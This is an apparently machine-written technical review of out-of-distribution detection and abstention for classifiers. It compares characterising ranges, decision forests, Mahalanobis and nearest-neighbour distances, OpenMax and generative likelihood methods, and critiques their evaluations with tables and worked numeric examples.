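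"All possible categories" means anything that might occur, not just a finite list of alternatives. A learner can compare one denomination with the others because it has examples of them, but nobody can supply examples of every token, washer and button that might enter the slot, so the description has to come from the class's own examples. In *Autonomous Agents and the Concept of Concepts*, Davidsson (1996) arrives at the same requirement for autonomous agents, which rely on their own sensors to act in their surroundings and have to distinguish the concepts they know from those they do not know, as well as from one another.

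Each step makes up for a weakness in the other. In the earlier example with classes A and B, the range for B excludes x = 20, which the discriminative classifier would accept. The value x = 1.5 falls within both ranges, but the discriminative classifier favours A by about seven to one. The second step can also catch some of the first step's mistakes. If the tree assigns a genuine coin to the wrong denomination, the coin will often fall outside that denomination's ranges, so the machine will return it instead of miscounting it.

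Ambiguity is still a problem, because an input at x = 2 passes the range check whichever class the first step chooses. To make the classifier abstain there, the designer has to add a minimum probability for the chosen class.

Davidsson tried several combinations of discriminative and characterising methods and reported that the results strongly supported the scheme. However, the public datasets in his 1995 tests were small. The iris dataset contains 150 flowers with four measurements each, and the wine dataset contains 178 samples with 13 measurements each. People had also chosen these measurements because they describe the objects well.

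### Ranges with gaps

Singh objects that ID3-SD assumes normally distributed features and needs examples of other classes to choose the tree's features and cut-off points. His alternative, IC2, learns each class separately from its own examples. It divides the values of a feature into intervals, initially about one standard deviation wide, deletes the empty ones and joins neighbours that both contain examples. In his example, five intervals contain 4, 2, 0, 0 and 1 examples. The first two become one range, the last stays separate, and the program rejects values in the gap. This would suit a coin denomination minted in both a light and a heavy alloy, since a single range around the mean would also accept the weights in between.

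IC2 can also combine features. If thickness and weight each have two ranges, they form four combinations. IC2 keeps only the combinations that contain training examples, so it can reject the thick but light coin. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so IC2 starts with single features and adds others only if they improve the description.

To judge improvement, IC2 measures recall, the share of the class that the description accepts, and precision, the share of accepted inputs that belong to the class. Measuring precision requires inputs from outside the class, so IC2 represents "all possible categories" literally, by spreading artificial points evenly over the feature space. But if a description has five independent ranges, each covering a fifth of its feature's span, only one artificial point in 3,125 falls inside all five. Precision is then almost perfect,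 and adding a sixth feature can improve it only slightly, even if foreign coins differ only on that feature. Real foreign coins are also far more similar to genuine ones than random points are.

Singh compared IC2 with his own version of ID3-SD, which also used artificial points. Each program learned one class and then had to accept a held-out tenth of that class and reject every member of the other classes. He used data on irises, wines, and regions of lung scans that a radiologist had labelled with four patterns of disease. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a program that rejects everything, calculated from the class sizes assuming every test input counts equally.

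| Class learned | ID3-SD version (%) | IC2 (%) | Rejecting everything (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris setosa | 93.5 | 98.7 | 95.2 |
| Iris versicolor | 90.4 | 89.3 | 95.2 |
| Iris virginica | 79.3 | 86.6 | 95.2 |
| Wine 1 | 89.5 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Wine 2 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 93.8 |
| Wine 3 | 88.2 | 97.5 | 96.4 |
| Emphysema | 93.2 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Honeycombing | 87.4 | 94.7 | 96.9 |
| Ground-glass opacity | 83.7 | 90.5 | 95.9 |
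| Consolidation | 95.9 | 100 | 98.4 |

IC2 was more accurate than Singh's version of ID3-SD on nine of the ten classes, but this is weak evidence that its descriptions are better. The iris tests used five flowers from the learned class and 100 from the others, so accuracy mostly measures how often the program rejects the other classes. A program that rejected everything would be useless, but it would be more accurate than ID3-SD on all ten classes and more accurate than IC2 on five.

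Singh also set α to 0.0001, which puts the limits almost four standard deviations from the mean. With ranges this wide, ID3-SD is likely to accept many inputs from similar classes. On Iris virginica, it must have accepted at least 16% of the other irises, because even if it had rejected every virginica, that would explain only five of its roughly 22 errors. A larger α might have reduced the gap considerably by narrowing the ranges. A fairer test would set both programs to accept the same share of the learned class and then compare how many other inputs they accept.

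### Learning from the inputs received in use

A machine in use collects unlabelled inputs, some of which belong to unknown classes. Davidsson's and Singh's ranges do not draw on these inputs. Xu, Chen and Gao (2025), in *On the Learning with Augmented Class via Forests*, use the unlabelled inputs to train LACForest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the label.

LACForest looks for regions of the feature space with more unlabelled inputs than the known classes can explain. Let a be the share of the labelled examples that fall in a region, b the share of the unlabelled inputs that fall there, and θ the overall share of unlabelled inputs that belong to unknown classes. The estimated share of unknown inputs in the region is

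1 − (1 − θ)a/b

or zero if this is negative. Suppose that half of the unlabelled coins are foreign, and that a region contains 10% of the labelled coins and 20% of the unlabelled ones. Genuine coins account for 0.5 × 10% = 5% of the unlabelled coins, so the other 15%, or three quarters of those in the region, are probably foreign.

This estimate changes how the trees grow. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a region is, equals 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. If all the labelled coins in a region are denomination A, the ordinary Gini impurity is 0 and the tree stops dividing the region. LACForest also includes the estimated share of foreign coins, which gives 1 − 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.375, so the algorithm keeps searching for a feature that separates them from A.

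The method first grows shallow trees, because the estimate needs many inputs in each region. It then labels the highest-scoring unlabelled inputs "unknown" and uses them to grow the trees further. The forest is therefore closer to a discriminative classifier with an additional "unknown" class than to a set of class descriptions. Its advantage over training on collected outliers is that its "unknown" examples come from the setting where the classifier will be used.

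Xu and colleagues tested LACForest on 17 data sets, treating half of the classes in each as unknown. They used 500 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled inputs, and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right known class or recognised that the class was unknown. LACForest averaged 88.4% accuracy. EULAC, an earlier method that also uses unlabelled inputs, averaged 86.5% but was significantly better on two data sets, one of sound features and one of measurements of dried beans. Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal class sizes made the shares of unknown inputs harder to estimate on those two.

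Methods that relied on labelled examples did worse. The best of them, the extreme value machine, averaged 74.7%. It uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate whether an input is unknown. One-versus-rest classifiers reached 59.6%, not far above the roughly 50% that calling everything unknown would score. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, however, the one-versus-rest classifiers scored higher than the extreme value machine, at 72.3% compared with 61.8%.

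These conditions favoured methods that use unlabelled inputs. Half of the inputs were unknown, and LACForest received the correct value of θ, which usually has to be estimated in practice. Further tests covered values of θ from 0.3 to 0.8. If only 1% of coins are foreign, 1,000 unlabelled coins include about ten foreign ones. A region with 10% of the genuine coins would contain about 99 genuine coins, give or take about ten by chance, so even if all the foreign coins fell there, the excess would be hard to recognise. LACForest also learns nothing about an unknown class that first appears after the unlabelled inputs were collected, although a range check at each leaf could still reject such a class.

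Ranges and ordinary trees both depend on features that are meaningful individually, such as the diameter of a coin. A single pixel in a photograph of an elephant can have almost any brightness, so a range for that pixel excludes very little. For images, Xu and colleagues used a neural network to compute the features and trained it together with a version of their trees that assigns inputs to branches by probability. With four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes unknown, this version reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for ARPL and 63.5% for a threshold on the softmax probability. The other two methods did not use the unlabelled images.

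## Measuring distance to each class inside a trained network

Images of the same class tend to have similar features in a trained network, even when their pixels differ. A designer can therefore extend Davidsson's combination of discriminating and characterising to photographs by training an ordinary discriminative classifier and then describing each class in the classifier's feature space.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a widely used detector of this kind. It needs no retraining of the network:

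1. Compute the features of every training image and average them within each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from each image's features the mean of its class, and compute a single covariance matrix S from all these differences. S contains the variance of each feature within the classes and the covariance of each pair of features.
3. For a new input with features z, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean and keep the smallest:

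M(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The classifier abstains when M(z) is above a threshold. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared difference by the variance of that feature and adds up the results. If they are correlated, it also accounts for unusual combinations of feature values, so the classifier could reject the thick but light coin that passed Davidsson's ranges.

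All classes share one covariance matrix because estimating a separate one for each would take too much data. With 512 features, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class.

The score treats each class as a normal distribution in feature space, which makes it a simple generative classifier. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that normal distributions with a shared covariance give class probabilities of exactly the form that a softmax layer computes. However, a softmax layer's probabilities do not imply that the features are normally distributed, because p(y|x) does not determine p(x|y). Lee and colleagues also found that choosing the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax. This supports using the normal distributions to classify images from known classes, but does not test how well they fit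 the edges of a class, where the detector must set its threshold.

A designer can also add a class later by computing its mean and updating S, without retraining the network.

### A feature that the classes share

Suppose a network computes two uncorrelated features. Class A has its mean at (0, 0) and class B at (4, 0), and the two are equally common. In both classes, the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.04. For an input at (0, 1), the squared distances are

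to A: 0²/1 + 1²/0.04 = 25

to B: 4²/1 + 1²/0.04 = 41

The second feature adds 25 to both distances, so it cancels when the classifier compares the classes. The log odds for A are (41 − 25)/2 = 8, which gives A a probability of 99.97%. A discriminative classifier would give the same answer for any value of the second feature.

If the features are normally distributed, 99% of A's members have a squared distance below 9.21, and only about one in 270,000 reaches 25. The characterising rule therefore rejects the input. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance would not reveal the problem, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally far from A's mean, even though (1, 0) is a typical member of A, with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.

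Without the second feature, the input's only value is 0, which is exactly A's mean, so its distance to A is 0 and no threshold can reject it. A real network can lack the second feature because that feature does not help separate A from B, so discriminative training does not push the network to compute it.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple linear network whose training penalises large weights. Weights on a direction that carries no information about the label add to the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best solution sets them to zero. An unknown input that differs from the known ones only in such directions therefore has the same features as a known input.

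Deep networks may shrink these directions without removing them. In principle, the Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If the network makes the second feature ten times smaller for every input, the variance falls to 0.0004 and the input's value falls to 0.1, so the squared distance is still 25. But computing S⁻¹ is numerically unstable when some variances are tiny, so implementations often add a small constant to every variance. With a constant of 0.01, the squared distance drops to 0.1²/0.0104, or about 0.96, and the detector accepts the input.

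Yang and colleagues tested networks on eight image collections, each limited to a single kind of image, such as satellite photographs, tissue samples or food. They held out about a third of the classes in each. In six of the eight, the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 effectively varied in only about as many directions as there were training classes. The table gives average AUROCs for detecting images of other kinds (far OOD) and images from the held-out classes (near OOD). DINOv2 is a network trained on varied images without class labels, and fine-tuning means training it further on the known classes.

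| Network | Score | Other kinds of image | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Maximum softmax probability | 0.810 | 0.730 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis distance | 0.912 | 0.724 |
| DINOv2, before fine-tuning | Mahalanobis distance | 0.996 | 0.623 |
| DINOv2, after fine-tuning | Mahalanobis distance | 0.914 | 0.727 |

With ResNet-50, measuring distance helped considerably in detecting other kinds of image but not the held-out classes. The two DINOv2 rows show that discriminative training weakened the features that distinguish a tissue sample from a street scene, but strengthened those that distinguish one tissue from another, which a detector also needs to recognise a new tissue.

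To keep both kinds of feature, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to classify images and also to predict the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the known classes. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 0.956 for other kinds of image and 0.776 for held-out classes. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes related remedies for this loss of information, known as feature collapse. These remedies either give the network an additional task that requires more information about the input or use an architecture that cannot lose information.

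### The original results and their tuning

Earlier layers may still contain information that the last layer has lost. Lee and colleagues therefore computed the distance at several layers and used a weighted sum of the results. Before scoring each input, they also shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that reduced the distance to the nearest class. They report that this shift can separate known from OOD inputs more clearly.

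The table shows how much each addition contributed for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD inputs.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 68% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer only | 45% | 0.939 |
| with changed inputs | 8% | 0.983 |
| with several layers | 9% | 0.984 |
| with both | 4% | 0.991 |

The basic distance did better than the softmax probability but worse than ODIN, so the detector's lead over ODIN depended on the additions. These require tuning the size of the pixel change and the weight of each layer. Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 known images and 1,000 images from the same OOD collection that they used for testing. They therefore tuned the detector for house numbers on examples of house numbers, which a designer facing unknown classes would not have.

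Lee and colleagues also tried tuning without OOD images, using adversarial examples instead. These are known images with small changes designed to make the classifier fail. The FPR95 for house numbers rose from 4% to 24%. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it rose from 8% to 58% for house numbers and from 9% to 43% for LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. In other cases it hardly changed, and the detector still beat ODIN when both used this tuning. But their claim that the detector maintains its performance without OOD examples does not hold for all their results. The 2018 figures from tuning with OOD images are best read as what the method can achieve when the designer knows which OOD inputs to expect.

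### Fitting the tail of each class

Using a shared covariance matrix means assuming that every class has the same spread. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) had earlier proposed OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax that sets a separate limit for each class. The method assumes that images of a class produce a consistent pattern across all the logits. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark should also raise the logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs.

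For each class, OpenMax averages the logits of the correctly classified training images and measures how far each image's logits are from this average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances (Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest). OpenMax uses the fitted distribution to convert a new input's distance into a probability that the input is an outlier for that class. Fitting only the largest distances makes sense because the decision to reject an input depends on the edge of the class, not its centre.

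OpenMax then reduces the highest logits according to these probabilities and adds the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class. Suppose the leading class has a logit of 10 and an outlier probability of 0.9. When OpenMax adjusts the top ten classes, it multiplies the leading logit by 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. This lowers the logit to 1.9 and moves the other 8.1 to "unknown". After a softmax over all the classes, the classifier abstains if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is too low.

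Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 15,000 images from 360 other classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but get high softmax probabilities. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than thresholding the softmax probability did at its best threshold. It was particularly good at rejecting fooling images, because they raise one logit without reproducing the usual pattern across the other 999. However, the designer chooses the number of distances in the tail and the other settings using a sample of images from unknown classes, so this method also relies on OOD examples.

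Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax will probably accept unknown classes that differ only slightly from a known class, such as another species of shark, and they keep the minimum probability partly for this reason. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) likewise found that OpenMax handles unknown classes well when they are far from the known ones, and attributes this to its using only distances within each class. In the same test, the extreme value machine did much worse than the softmax probability. It fits its curves to distances between different known classes, and those classes were a poor guide to what unknown inputs would look like.

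### Distance to the nearest training examples

A single mean also describes a class poorly if its members form separate groups, like the coins minted in two alloys. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, don't assume that a class's features have any particular shape. They scale every feature vector to length 1, store the vectors of all the training images, and score a new input by its distance to the k-th nearest stored vector, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. They report that the method performs poorly without the scaling. Setting the threshold requires only known images.

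The search covers all the training data unless the designer restricts it to the class the classifier chose, so the images closest to an input could belong to a different class.

On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 29%, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance from the same network. The average hides large differences between the five OOD collections:

| OOD collection | Mahalanobis FPR95 | Nearest-neighbour FPR95 |
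|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 9% | 28% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 68% | 19% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 6% | 25% |
| Textures | 23% | 27% |
| Places | 84% | 48% |

The Mahalanobis distance was better on three collections but failed badly on the other two. Nearest-neighbour distance was more consistent, which matters when the designer doesn't know what kinds of input to expect.

Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to no longer assuming that the features within each class are normally distributed, and a statistical test confirmed that they were not. They also tested both scores on a network trained to give images of the same class similar features. Nearest-neighbour distance again did better, with an average FPR95 of 11%, compared with 17% for the other score.

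The drawback of avoiding assumptions about shape is that every stored example affects the result. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that training features far from the centre of the data can lie closer to near-OOD inputs than to known ones. A few unusual or mislabelled images could therefore make an otherwise empty region look familiar. Measuring distance to the 50th neighbour instead of the first gives some protection, because a handful of stray examples cannot make the score low on their own.

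Euclidean distance also gives little weight to features with small values. In the example with classes A and B, dividing the second feature by ten would leave the exact Mahalanobis distance unchanged, but would bring the input at (0, 1) much closer to A's training examples in Euclidean distance.

### Relative distance for near OOD inputs

With two features, a difference of five standard deviations is easy to detect. With 512 independent features, known inputs have an average squared distance of 512, with a standard deviation of 32, and the 99% cut-off is about 589. An unknown class that differs by five standard deviations on a single feature has an average squared distance of only 537. The AUROC falls to about 0.7 because ordinary variation in the other 511 features hides the difference.

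In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD data. The OOD images differed from the known ones along the 120 directions of greatest variance. Distances along the remaining directions were similar for both sets of images, but still made up a large part of the total distance.

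Their solution, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more normal distribution to all the training data, ignoring the labels. It subtracts the squared distance to this overall distribution, M₀(z), from the squared distance to each class, and keeps the smallest result. A feature with the same distribution in every class contributes almost equally to both distances, so it adds almost nothing to the score. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, where OOD inputs differed from the known data on only one feature, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1.

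The unknown class in the simulation differed on a feature that also separated the known classes. In the two-feature example it differs on the other one. The overall distribution there has its mean at (2, 0) and variances of 5 and 0.04, which gives

| Input | Squared distance to the nearest class | Squared distance to the overall distribution | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), A's mean | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
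| (0, 1) | 25 | 25.8 | −0.8 |
| (2, 0), midway | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (20, 0) | 256 | 64.8 | 191.2 |

The relative distance at (0, 1) is the same as at A's mean, so the detector accepts this input, which it rejected when using the original distance. Unlike a detector based on the softmax probability, it still rejects inputs far beyond B, such as (20, 0). But it becomes more sensitive to differences between known classes by ignoring what they have in common, which a characteristic description is supposed to include.

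On real near OOD data, the trade-off was usually worthwhile. For networks trained from scratch, the AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.810 with CIFAR-100 as the known data, from 0.885 to 0.897 with CIFAR-10, and from 0.531 to 0.690 on genetic sequences. The softmax probability, a discriminative score, reached 0.801, 0.893 and 0.665 on the same tasks, so most of the gain only closed the gap between the original distance and the softmax probability.

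The gains were larger for networks trained only on other data, not on the known classes. On user requests to a digital assistant, using the relative distance instead of the original raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning on the known classes, the original distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the features that do not separate the classes.

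A more accurate classifier does not always make distances more useful. On the genetic sequences, test accuracy rose from 82% to 86% between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, but the AUROC of the original distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531. Detection with the relative distance improved along with accuracy, as Vaze and colleagues found for logit-based scores.

### Correcting for the length of the feature vector

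Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, asked why the Mahalanobis distance works well with some networks and poorly with others that classify just as accurately. They traced much of the difference to the length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared values). In many networks, the lengths varied widely within and between classes, whereas the vectors of a class would all have similar lengths if its features followed a normal distribution in many dimensions.

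This distorts the shared covariance. Suppose the features of class A point roughly along the first axis and those of class B along the second. Within each class, directions vary by about 6 degrees, and lengths average 10 with a standard deviation of 4. A varies mostly along the first axis and B along the second, so the shared matrix has a variance of about 8.6 along both, which is too wide for each class in the direction perpendicular to its own axis. An input at (3, 3) has a short feature vector pointing halfway between the classes. Its squared distance to each class is about 6.7, so a detector with a cut-off of 9.21 would accept it.

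Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. In this example, that leaves only the small variation in direction, so the shared variance falls to about 0.005 and the squared distance of the same input rises to about 117.

In the real networks, inputs with short vectors tended to get low distances whether they were known or not. Detection became worse when Müller and Hein shortened the vectors of OOD images and improved when they lengthened them. The effect of vector length also explains a failure on plain black or single-coloured images, which activate few features and so produce short vectors. One network, SwinV2-B, failed 10 of 17 tests on such simple artificial images before the correction and none after it.

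Across 44 networks trained on ImageNet and tested on five OOD collections, the correction lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 42.5% to 34.9% and that of the relative distance from 41.8% to 38.9%. The corrected Mahalanobis distance was therefore better on average than the relative distance. Nearest-neighbour distance, which already used vectors of length 1, averaged 48.9%. Fitting a normal distribution to suitably scaled features can therefore work better than discarding the normal distribution.

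The correction also spread the false alarms across more classes. With SwinV2-B and a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, they came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before the correction and 728 after it. A shared covariance can make a detector reject some classes far more often than others, which an overall false alarm rate of 5% does not show.

The correction did not help every network. It raised the FPR95 of a standard ResNet-50 from 49.5% to 52.0%, and it made two vision transformers slightly worse because their vectors already had similar lengths. Near OOD inputs also remained difficult. On unknown classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's, the correction lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 from 81% to 62%, but the energy score did better, at 48%.

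*MahaVar* (2026) adds to the corrected distance a measure of how much the distances vary across classes, because known inputs tend to lie much closer to one class mean than to the others. This would not help at (0, 1) in the two-feature example, where the squared distances are 25 and 41. They differ by 16, the same as the squared distances of 0 and 16 at A's mean.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, made the strength of the correction adjustable by dividing each feature vector by its length raised to a power β. Setting β to 0 leaves the features unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives Müller and Hein's method. They chose β for each network from the shape of the known data, without using OOD examples. Across 12 networks, the average FPR95 was 37.2% without correction, 36.0% with full correction and 35.3% with the chosen β. Müller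 and Hein's average gain was much larger, but it included more networks with severe problems.

Janiak and colleagues also found that one network could be more than 10 points more accurate than another at classification and still be no better at detection by distance. A designer therefore cannot choose a network for detection by its accuracy, or assume that a detector that worked on one network will work on another.

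## Building a generative model of each class

The distances in feature space depend on what a discriminative network happened to learn. A designer can remove this dependence by modelling the inputs themselves, which is the fullest way to characterise a class. For each class y, the designer trains a model of p(x|y) on the examples of that class, and the classifier then handles a new input x in three steps:

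1. Compute log p(x|y) under the model of every class.
2. If even the highest value is below a threshold, abstain.
3. Otherwise, return the class with the highest p(x|y) p(y).

The Mahalanobis distance method follows the same steps, but it fits normal distributions to a network's features rather than to the input. Researchers model images or sentences directly with neural networks that can also generate new examples.

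### Searching each class for the closest match

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, trained a separate image generator for each of the ten digits in MNIST. The generator G_k turns a short list of numbers, z, into a picture of digit k. To classify an image x, the program searches for the z that brings each generator closest to it:

d_k(x) = min over z of ‖x − G_k(z)‖

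The program returns the digit with the smallest distance and abstains if that distance is too large. Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns by trying to fool a second network that tells real images from generated ones. To find a suitable z for a GAN, the program tries many random lists of numbers and then refines the best one. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images and reconstruct them, so the half that compresses can produce z without a search. Both versions use the distance to the closest match instead of calculating p(x|y).

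On ordinary MNIST digits, the VAEs were 98.4% accurate and the GANs 97.8%, compared with 96.9% for copying the label of the nearest training image. An ordinary discriminative network was more accurate than any of them.

The rejection test mixed the MNIST test images with 31,460 characters from Omniglot, a collection of 50 alphabets, so 76% of the inputs belonged to no known class. At the strictest possible threshold, a softmax probability of 1, the discriminative network classified 5,644 images, of which 343 were Omniglot characters. Its selective risk therefore never fell below 6.1%. With the generators, a strict enough threshold reduced the selective risk to zero. One of the Omniglot characters that the discriminative network labelled with the highest confidence was about ten times as far from its closest generated digit as real digits usually were from theirs.

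At high coverage, the order reversed because the discriminative network made fewer mistakes on the digits. Wang and colleagues then let the generators decide whether to abstain and the discriminative network choose the label. This combination's selective risk was no higher than the discriminative network's at any level of coverage. Like Davidsson's scheme, it uses a characterising check first and then a discriminative classifier.

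Wang and colleagues made the test easier by removing the Omniglot characters that looked like digits. Their generators could also draw images outside their own class. The generator for 8 could draw something close to a 5, which caused wrong labels, and a generator that flexible might match an unknown character too. In 2017, Wang and colleagues knew of no generator that could capture the variety of ImageNet photographs.

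### When unfamiliar images get higher likelihoods

Models that do calculate a likelihood have a more basic problem, which Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019. A model trained on one image collection can assign higher likelihoods to images from another collection than to its own. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) recounts that models of CIFAR-10 did this with house numbers, and models of clothing pictures did it with handwritten digits. A detector that rejects low likelihoods would accept these OOD images more readily than the known ones. Better generators have not solved the problem, since Ding and colleagues also found it in a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that learns to remove noise from images.

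One explanation is that the likelihood mostly measures background and low-level properties such as colour, brightness and texture. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020), the best density model trained on ImageNet had an average surprisal of 2.59 bits for each of the 150,528 values in a photograph, or about 390,000 bits in total. Knowing which of 1,000 classes the photograph shows can reduce this by at most 10 bits on average. A model trained for likelihood therefore gains far more from predicting textures well than from learning what distinguishes a dog from other classes. A related explanation is that smooth, simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show, because each pixel is easy to predict from the ones next to it.

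A third explanation is that a high likelihood does not make an input typical. Suppose known images consist of 3,072 independent values, each normally distributed around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 2. Unfamiliar images have the same average but less contrast, with a standard deviation of 1. Under an exact model of the known images, the average surprisal (negative natural log-likelihood) of an unfamiliar image is 1,152 lower than that of a known one, while the surprisal of known images has a standard deviation of only about 39. The detector would therefore accept every unfamiliar image before any known one. A two-sided test, which also rejects inputs whose likelihood is unusually high, would separate them almost perfectly.

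Others attribute these high likelihoods to errors in the model. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which tests inputs in the noise space of a generative model, describes this as a challenge to the typicality explanation. If the source of the training images could never produce a house number, an exact model would give house numbers a density of zero, so a high likelihood must be a mistake. This argument does not hold if house numbers are merely very unlikely. In the example above, known images practically never have such low contrast, but the exact density is still highest there because low-contrast images occupy only a tiny part of the space.

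Density also depends on how the input is represented. Suppose a measurement x of known inputs lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, which is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1. Recording v = x⁴ instead loses no information, but the density of v is 1/(2x²), which is about 0.6 for the first input and 50 for the second. A density threshold could therefore reject the second input when x is recorded and the first when v is recorded. Even an exact model can identify unusual inputs by their density only if someone has chosen a representation in which density corresponds to familiarity.

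### Dividing by a background likelihood

A ratio of two densities does not have this last problem, because changing the representation multiplies both by the same factor. Ren and colleagues, who later proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance, used such a ratio for genetic sequences in 2019. Besides the model of the known data, they trained a background model on copies of the data with random changes. The score is

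log p(x) − log p_background(x)

The random changes should destroy the content but leave the surface statistics, which then cancel in the likelihood ratio. Suppose a known sentence has a log likelihood of −40 under the main model and −60 under the background model, while a short sentence about something else has −30 and −35. The second sentence looks more familiar under the main model alone, but its log likelihood ratio is 5, compared with 20 for the known sentence.

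The earlier objection was that the probability of an input being OOD depends on its likelihood under the OOD source as well as on p(x). The background model stands in for that unknown source. It can help only to the extent that unfamiliar inputs fit it better than known inputs do, and the designer has to choose the random changes without seeing the unfamiliar inputs.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several other corrections. One adjusts for input complexity, measured for instance by the size of the compressed image. A compressor implicitly assigns a probability to each file, so this is also a kind of likelihood ratio. Likelihood regret measures how much the likelihood would rise if the model were adjusted to fit the new input, and needs no OOD examples. Another trains several models and penalises inputs on which their likelihoods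 disagree, but this multiplies the computation needed for training.

In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) tested likelihood ratios on requests to digital assistants. Their generative classifier is a single network that predicts each word from the class and the preceding words. Summing the log probabilities of the words gives log p(x|y), and summing p(x|y) p(y) over the classes gives p(x). To train the background model, they replaced each word in the training data with a random word with probability 0.5.

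They used two kinds of OOD request. People wrote about 4,600 requests outside the 12 known types for ROSTD, a collection they released. One example is asking the assistant to make coffee. The other OOD requests came from types they held out of SNIPS, an existing collection with seven types of request. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | ROSTD, written as OOD | SNIPS, held-out types |
|---|---|---|
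| Maximum softmax probability | 0.708 | 0.935 |
| Softmax probabilities compared with class frequencies | 0.958 | 0.945 |
| Likelihood, model without classes | 0.954 | 0.817 |
| Likelihood, generative classifier | 0.974 | 0.852 |
| Likelihood ratio, generative classifier | 0.982 | 0.958 |

On ROSTD, the generative classifier did better than every discriminative score, even without the ratio. But most of its lead over the softmax probability disappears in the second row, where the discriminative score allows for unequal class sizes. On SNIPS, the plain likelihood was much worse than the softmax probability, and only the ratio made the generative classifier competitive.

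The last row also uses the best kind of random replacement for each collection. On ROSTD, this meant drawing replacement words in proportion to the square root of their frequency. The same choice on SNIPS gives an AUROC of 0.942, slightly below the best discriminative score, though results on SNIPS varied by several points depending on which types were held out. For the model without classes, two of the three kinds of replacement lowered the AUROC on ROSTD, from 0.954 to 0.947 and 0.936, although Gangal and colleagues state that the ratio always improved on the likelihood. The ratio is a useful correction, but its success depends on the kind of replacement, which is hard to choose without OOD examples.

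### Generative classification of photographs

Mackowiak and colleagues built a generative classifier for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used an invertible network, which turns an image x into a list z of equally many numbers and can turn z back into the image. Each class has a normal distribution in the space of z, with mean μ_y and a variance of 1 in every direction. The likelihood of the image is then

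log p(x|y) = −½‖z − μ_y‖² + log|det J(x)| + constant

The second term measures how much the network stretches the space around x. It is the same for every class, so it cancels when the classifier assigns a label. The label depends only on the class frequencies and the distances to the class means, but the test for abstaining uses both terms.

An invertible network trained only for likelihood classifies very poorly, as expected if the label accounts for only 10 of 390,000 bits. Mackowiak and colleagues therefore added a discriminative term to the training loss and varied its weight, β. They used a two-sided test of the likelihood to detect OOD inputs, which were ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and artificial snow.

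| Classifier | Accuracy on clean photographs | Average AUROC for corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Density model only (β = 0) | does not classify | 0.775 |
| β = 1 | 67.3% | 0.679 |
| β = 2 | 71.7% | 0.736 |
| β = 8 | 74.6% | 0.659 |
| β = 32 | 76.2% | 0.558 |
| Discriminative term only | 76.3% | 0.442 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 77.4% | not tested |

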